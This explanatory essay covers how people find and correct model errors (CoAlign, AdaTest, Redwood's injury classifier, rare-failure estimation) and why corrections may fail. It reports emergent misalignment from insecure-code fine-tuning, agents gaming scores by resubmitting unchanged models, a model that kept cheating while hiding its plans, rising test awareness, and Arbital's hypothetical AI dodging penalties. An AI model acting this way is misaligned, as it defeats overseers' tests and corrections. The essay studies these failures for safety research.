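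The models now disagree about an example that has only feature 3. The local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. If the teacher labels it 0, the only weights that fit all three examples are (0, 2, 0). These differ from the local model's weights, but the two models agree on every example within the concept, because features 1 and 2 always occur together there. Without that label, the global model would have kept giving some weight to a feature that doesn't matter.

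When someone adds a new concept, CoAlign also compares the retrained global model with the local models of all earlier concepts. If the classifier has learned from the teacher's neutral sentences that every mention of religion is neutral, it may misclassify "I love Islam", and comparing it with the local model for an earlier concept about sentences with "love" will reveal the mistake. Programmers similarly rerun old tests after changing a program.

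Khani and Ribeiro first compared CoAlign with AdaTest, an earlier tool that also used GPT-3 to find errors. They looked at six concepts that AdaTest's users had already tried to fix in a model that detects duplicate questions. CoAlign found about five more types of error in each. For example, the model treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates.

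The researchers then tested whether teaching a second concept damaged the first. For each tool, AdaTest and CoAlign, they labelled 50 sentences on which the model's answer changed after it was taught the second concept. With one pair of concepts, the second concept broke 24 answers and fixed 2 with AdaTest's data, and broke 7 and fixed 5 with CoAlign's. With another pair, it broke 18 and fixed 18 with AdaTest's data, and broke 9 and fixed 20 with CoAlign's.

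In another experiment, the seed reviews were misleading because every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative. After training on more reviews like these, the model was right on 98.6% of similarly biased reviews but only 80.7% of all reviews with those phrases, slightly below its initial 82.6%. With the same number of labels, CoAlign reached 94.5% because GPT-3 wrote reviews that broke the pattern. A highly accurate model supplied the labels, so this result shows what CoAlign can do with a teacher who rarely makes mistakes.

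The benefit was much smaller when CoAlign chose examples from an existing collection instead of having GPT-3 write them. On two language-inference concepts, it averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for uncertainty sampling and 89.6% for random selection. Most of CoAlign's value may therefore come from generating cases that the collection lacks.

In a pilot study, four people, three of whom had no knowledge of AI, used CoAlign for five to seven rounds. The disagreements moved towards the edge of each concept until the users no longer knew the right label. That is a sensible place to stop, and the result agrees with Kulesza and colleagues' finding that people's concepts change as they label. But four people are too few to show how well the method works in general. The experiments also covered only classification, not free-text generation, and CoAlign can't settle a dispute between two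 teachers who want different labels for the same sentence.

Later systems have automated more of the teacher's work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce known safety failures, such as flattery and political bias, with little human involvement.

### When narrow training changes conduct widely

CoAlign was built to catch a concept that interferes with neighbouring concepts, but in emergent misalignment the interference extends to unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions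 unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When GPT-4.1, a newer model, was fine-tuned the same way, the figure was about 50%.

Training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice had similar effects, producing harmful answers in up to 40% of cases. Even lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had some effect, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and that the smallest kind of adapter can produce it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies considerably from one question to another.

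The control experiments matter most for a teacher. Betley and colleagues trained other models in the same way on secure code, and these did not become broadly harmful. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request gave an innocent reason for it, such as teaching a class about security. These results suggest that a model learns from the intent the examples seem to show as well as from the examples themselves.

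*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a small group of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a general pattern of bad behavior that the model had already learned, which is easier than learning to behave badly only when writing code.

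These results don't show that a few honest corrections will make a model malicious. The experiments used thousands of examples that all shared the same kind of flaw, and training on good code was harmless. The danger is greater when a teacher's corrections are consistently bad in the same way. Fine-tuning a shop's assistant on thousands of replies that hide a fee is much closer to the insecure-code experiment than correcting its links to the wrong help article. Careless labels may also be harmful, since Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on incorrect answers written by people led to broad misalignment, though those models also tended to become incoherent.

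The controls suggest giving the reason for any example that would look bad by itself. A teacher who needs a model to write flawed code for a security course should mention the course in the request. She can also penalise changes to the model's answers to other requests, which serves the same purpose as C3PO's examples of unchanged behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions such a penalty among recent attempts to keep fine-tuning narrow. Testing only the corrected task would have missed the problem, because the insecure-code models wrote insecure code as they were trained to do.

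Good behaviour can also spread from one area to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health than one given the same amount of ordinary training. On one test of cheating in impossible programming tasks, its score for good conduct rose from 0.14 to 0.40. It did significantly worse on one test, and its improvement in general misalignment was small enough to be chance.

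The result shows that it can be useful for training to affect a model's answers beyond the subject taught. It doesn't show how far a single correction would spread, because these models learned from rewards over many conversations. A teacher who corrects a dishonest answer about medicine would probably want the model to become more honest about law too, but one who asks for shorter medical answers may not want shorter legal ones. Model editors' measure of locality counts both changes as damage if the legal questions are in the unrelated set.

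### Automated researchers and ten known failures

A developer can treat individual errors as signs of a general failure and look for a training method that reduces it, instead of correcting each error separately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find such methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and answering confidently without knowing the answer. The target models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

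For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper about it before testing it. It then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the target model. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but couldn't see the test questions, and another model checked the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers.

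The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues averaged these fractions across the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

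The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents did not know about and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The corrected models also did better in almost every comparison of open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When an agent worked on only one benchmark, its method did not generalise. Similarly, a correction tested on one phrasing may fail on another. Most methods trained the target model on its own answers, so it could improve without imitating a stronger model.

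For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety developed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with each person spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between people and agents. The people had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, so luck in the scoring raises it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks, which suggests that getting a method right the first time is hard. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results.

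In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a test of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The training targeted the same ten failures, so the result is little evidence of how the model behaves otherwise.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through long further training. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title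 drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

People still have to find the failures, because an agent has no score to improve until someone does. In this study, someone had noticed each failure, defined it and built several ways to measure it before the agents began.

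## Errors the teacher does not find

A teacher can correct only the errors she finds, and she can miss one for three reasons. Suppose she is responsible for the online shop's assistant, which sometimes gives customers dangerous advice about faulty kettles. It may do this so rarely that she never checks a reply with the error. She may read such a reply and think it is right. Or the assistant may answer well while she is testing it and badly when a customer asks. Checking more replies makes her more likely to find a rare error, but it helps little with an error she can't recognise and may not help at all with one that appears only outside her tests.

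### What a thousand clean checks allow

Say the teacher draws n replies at random from real use and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is r and the replies are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

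n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

r ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean checks the limit is 0.3%, so a million uses could still include 3,000 failures. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the checks can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, she would need about three million clean checks. Accepting 90% confidence lowers the limit only a little, to 2.3/n, which *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a collection meet a description, uses when a sample contains no match.

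Language models are usually tested on far fewer questions than they receive in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of questions and daily use at billions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 930.

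### Why a search finds more failures but gives no limit

Suppose the assistant would answer 100 of a million customer messages dangerously. Fifty of those 100 are about batteries, a topic with only 500 messages. A random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 100. If the teacher instead reads the replies to 100 battery messages, she will find about ten dangerous ones. Teachers using ICE searched for rare examples for the same reason.

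But ten failures in 100 is the rate for messages about batteries, and the rate for all messages is one in 10,000. If her search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because it requires each check to be as likely to hit a failure as an ordinary use is. She looked where she expected failures, and the remaining ones may be about something that didn't occur to her.

The teacher can still estimate a failure rate from an uneven sample if she knows how uneven it is. Suppose a program draws 1,000 messages, half about batteries and half about everything else. Each battery message is 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as in ordinary use, so each battery failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. About 50 of the replies to battery messages will be failures, and together they count as 0.05 failures in 1,000 messages, or 50 in a million, which is the correct rate for battery failures.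 The other 500 draws will almost certainly miss the 50 dangerous replies per million on other topics, so the estimate for all messages will be half the true figure.

This reweighting is called importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies it to models that get almost every problem in a benchmark right, using a procedure that learns in stages which problems to draw more often. A teacher who types whatever queries come to mind can't reweight her results, because she doesn't know how likely she was to find each message.

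A language model can also fail on a question it answered correctly earlier, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a brief first test to decide which questions to run again.

### AdaTest

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a language model to help people search for a model's errors. Their tool, AdaTest, starts with a few test sentences on a topic, such as "I am a racial minority", which a sentiment classifier should not call negative. GPT-3 writes many similar sentences, and AdaTest runs them through the classifier and lists the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid tests and sorts them into topics, and GPT-3 uses them as examples for its next batch. In one session, the tests progressed from "This is not good", which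 the classifier got right, to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated 94% likely to be positive.

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write tests from templates. Another 24 people, none with a technical background, looked for acceptable political statements that a moderation system would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always wrote their own statements first, so practice may explain some of the difference, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

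In CheckList's tests, the sentiment classifier misclassified only 4% of a set that included clearly positive sentences. AdaTest's users later found failures on such sentences. For example, the classifier called "I really like this place" neutral, although it classified "I really liked this place" correctly.

Repairing these failures often caused others. After training on neutral statements about immigration, a classifier also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The user finds such overcorrections by searching again after each repair. Failures became hard to find after an average of about three to four rounds per topic. For a model that detects duplicate questions, this process raised accuracy on a separate set of difficult pairs from 44.4% to 53.8%. Training instead on examples from CheckList's templates lowered it to 32.9%.

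A model may still have failures that have become hard to find. CoAlign later searched the concepts that AdaTest's users had tried to fix and still found failures.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In the same year, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to remove almost every failure of one kind from a model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they built a classifier to reject a story's next sentence if it adds an injury to any character. They used adversarial training, searching for inputs that made the classifier fail and then training it on them.

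They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote injuries that it failed to detect, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers compared the classifier before and after all this extra training:

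| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The search took twice as long after training, but the failure rate on random excerpts did not change. There was little room for improvement on the random test. Ziegler and colleagues had set the classifier to reject anything slightly suspicious, including about a quarter of harmless excerpts, so even the first version missed only two injuries. With two misses in 2,447, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.26%, and one classifier could be several times more reliable than the other without a detectable difference on this test.

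Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later said that the project "fell well short" of its target and that Redwood regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Using the tool, a team member had needed about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

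Redwood Research had told contractors to get the lowest classifier score they could while still describing an injury. Most contractors therefore wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to someone's death the day before, and the classifier was trained on few blatant injuries of the kind it later missed. Redwood also suspects that the classifier learned to recognise signs that a text was written as an attack. If so, it would have become more careful with such text without becoming more reliable on other text.

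The learner was also a problem. Even after training, the classifier gave more than 99% of the tool-written examples in a validation set less than a 50% chance of being injuries, although most of them were. Redwood thinks its models were too small to learn much from these corrections. Similarly, the recipe learner could not fit its labels, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

### Measuring failures too rare to sample

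A language model gives every possible reply a probability, and counting failures ignores this evidence. A question may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a dangerous reply that nobody has yet seen. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of questions and use the highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set.

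They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a dangerous reply with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so it should shrink to 2.25 with 10,000 questions and to about 1.7 with 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then produce a dangerous reply about once in every 50 attempts.

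Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their predictions for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. If the shop starts selling electric scooters, its customers will ask new questions, and the old forecast may no longer apply.

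Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz make the failure more common before they measure it. Their main example is a model fine-tuned to write secure code. The model must write a comparison of two secret codes whose running time reveals nothing about them, but it occasionally writes an ordinary comparison. Both the original model and the fine-tuned one usually make no such error in 2,000 attempts, so a test of that size can't show whether fine-tuning helped.

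Their method, ALE, calculates how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next word, and then pushes the original model in the opposite direction until it fails often. For a word u, the altered model's probability is

log p(u) = log p_original(u) + α × [log p_original(u) − log p_tuned(u)] − a constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common. At α = 4.5, the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or about 12%. The word probabilities in those 124 failures also show how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. If it fell fivefold with each step of 1, for instance, the rate would be about one in 58,000 by the time α reached −1.

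A straight-line forecast over such a distance could easily be wrong, so Reichherzer and colleagues checked it against direct measurements. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled attempts, ALE could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Direct testing can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure rates that low. ALE requires all the next-word probabilities from both models, so the teacher of a black-box model can't use it. Someone also has to define the failure beforehand.

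### Errors that look right

The rule of three holds only if the teacher recognises every failure she sees. If she recognises only a share d of them, the chance that she reports no failures is (1 − dr)ⁿ, and the limit rises to 3/(dn). If d is one half, the limit after 1,000 checks with no reported failures is 6,000 failures per million uses instead of 3,000. If she can't recognise the failure at all, no number of checks sets a limit.

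A teacher who reads only English can miss errors in a translation into Chinese. In one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's tests, a commercial system translated a sentence praising some wontons into Chinese. Translated back into English, the result is "I can't believe how good these ghosts are", from which the teacher can see that something is wrong. But translating back can introduce new errors. In another test, the Chinese correctly described some beans as delicious, and the translation back into English left that out. The teacher might then have changed a translation that was already right.

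People can also misjudge what counts as an error for someone else. In the study of the moderation system, participants wrote some statements on behalf of the opposing political side. Raters from that side were only half as likely to accept these statements as ones written by their own members. A teacher who misjudges another group's views in this way may confidently give wrong labels, and retraining will make the model repeat them.

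A critic model, which comments on another model's outputs, may help the teacher find errors they would otherwise miss. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey of ways to judge generated text, reports that in a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they had overlooked.

How much a critic helps depends largely on whether it catches errors that the teacher misses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are wrong, that the teacher would recognise 60 of them without help, and that a critic flags 50 of the 100. If the critic's misses are unrelated to hers, it will flag about 20 of the 40 she would have missed, and she could find 80 in total. If it learned from judgements like hers, it may miss the same 40 and add nothing. It will also flag some good replies. If it flags 5% of the 9,900, that is 495 false alarms, and only about one flag in eleven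 will mark a real error. She still has to decide which flags are right, and that is hardest for the errors she couldn't see by herself.

### Behaviour that changes during a test

A check can also fail because the model behaves differently when someone is checking it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run in which a model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that a situation is probably a test, rose from 2% to 20.6%. This increase makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though it doesn't show that the model misbehaved outside tests. A model can recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

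If all of the teacher's corrections come from test conversations, they fit both the rule "give honest answers" and the rule "give honest answers in conversations that look like tests". This is the same problem as in the licence-plate example, with the signs of a test in place of the even digit. A model that has learned the second rule makes no errors while the teacher is watching, so she has nothing to correct. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules, because a model that has learned either rule will pass them.

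This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Redwood suspects that its small classifier became careful mainly with text that looked like an attack, because its extra training examples all looked that way. Random samples of real conversations are better evidence than staged tests, but a failure the teacher finds there may already have harmed a customer.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

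Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that correcting known failures one at a time will not make a capable optimiser safe. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. If its best plan is harmful and the programmers penalise that plan, its next best plan will probably be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI that tries to maximise human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise other known drugs. It then plans to invent a new drug, to pay humans to administer heroin, and to persuade people to take it voluntarily, and the programmers block each plan. The AI goes back to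 helping with the rubbish and seems safe. Once it is too capable for anyone to change it against its will, it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

Blocking harmful plans one at a time may not be enough. Suppose 500 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one. The AI will carry out a harmful plan unless the programmers block all 500, and a more capable AI may think of another 500.

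The argument applies only when the system searches for high-scoring plans, there are too many similar plans for anyone to list, and the programmers lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check every other square and be sure that none is equivalent. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because it has an exact definition of checkmate.

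Yudkowsky has a related worry about training, where nobody writes the penalties by hand. He expects a system trained for a target to mostly match it, but with odd exceptions. He compares these to inputs that look ordinary to people but are built to make today's neural networks fail. Random tests may almost never include such an input, but a system that searches through unusual plans is more likely to reach one. He doesn't think developers can remove all the exceptions just by using more computing power.

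### Replies, and what experiments have tested

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of this. In a comment on the Arbital article, he wrote that a system built to maximise one thing minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed". He takes this as a reason to build a different kind of system, and expects most sensible developers to do so. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he put the chance that alignment methods will scale well, as a good algorithm does, at more than a third. He understood Yudkowsky to put it below 10%. Both figures are personal estimates rather than experimental results.

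One reply to the argument is that corrections generalise. Each penalty in the heroin story blocks one category of plan, whereas a training example can change a model's answers to many other inputs. As evidence, AdaTest's corrections improved accuracy on question pairs from another source, and the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents. But these experiments mostly tested whether a correction applies to similar cases, and did not test whether it holds when a capable system has something to gain by finding an exception.

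Redwood's project comes closer, because people searched for the exceptions. They kept finding them after each round of training, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the weaknesses were old ones that the corrections had not fixed. But the contractors did the optimising, and the classifier had no plans of its own. OpenAI's experiment on reward gaming is a more direct example of training that produced behaviour close to what was penalised. After researchers penalised a model's plans to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped revealing the plans.

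Redwood Research's classifier failed when it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury. Redwood argues that these failures may be a poor guide to the catastrophes that worry it most, such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it, because those would take great skill. It reasons that a model skilled enough to do this should also be able to avoid doing it, if its training gave it the right incentives. The injury project did not test that claim.

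Another reply is decomposition: a teacher who builds a system from parts can check each part on a narrower range of inputs and replace those that fail. But passing 1,000 random checks on each part gives a weaker guarantee than passing 1,000 on the whole system. If a system has ten parts, any of which can make it fail, each could pass its checks and still have a failure rate of 0.3%, so the system's rate could be about 3%. Passing 1,000 checks of the whole system would put the limit at 0.3%. Checks on the parts can also miss errors in how they work together. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could inspect the steps that matter most in a capable system. A good Go player learns an intuition for the game by playing, and can't fully explain it in words. The evidence for decomposition in machine teaching comes from text classifiers, so it doesn't test his objection.

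A teacher can also combine corrections with other evidence, such as random samples of real use, output probabilities and measurements of the model's activations. Jones and colleagues' forecasts and ALE show that probabilities can be used to estimate the size of a risk when a thousand ordinary checks would probably find nothing. Both methods start from a failure that someone has already described, so they help more with rare errors than with errors nobody has thought of.

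Arbital recommends letting an AI use only the kinds of plan that people have approved, rather than any plan they haven't yet forbidden. The shop assistant that chooses from 1,000 help articles already works this way. If the staff have checked all 1,000, it can still send a customer the wrong article, but it can't give unchecked advice about a faulty kettle. It also can't answer a question that none of the articles covers.
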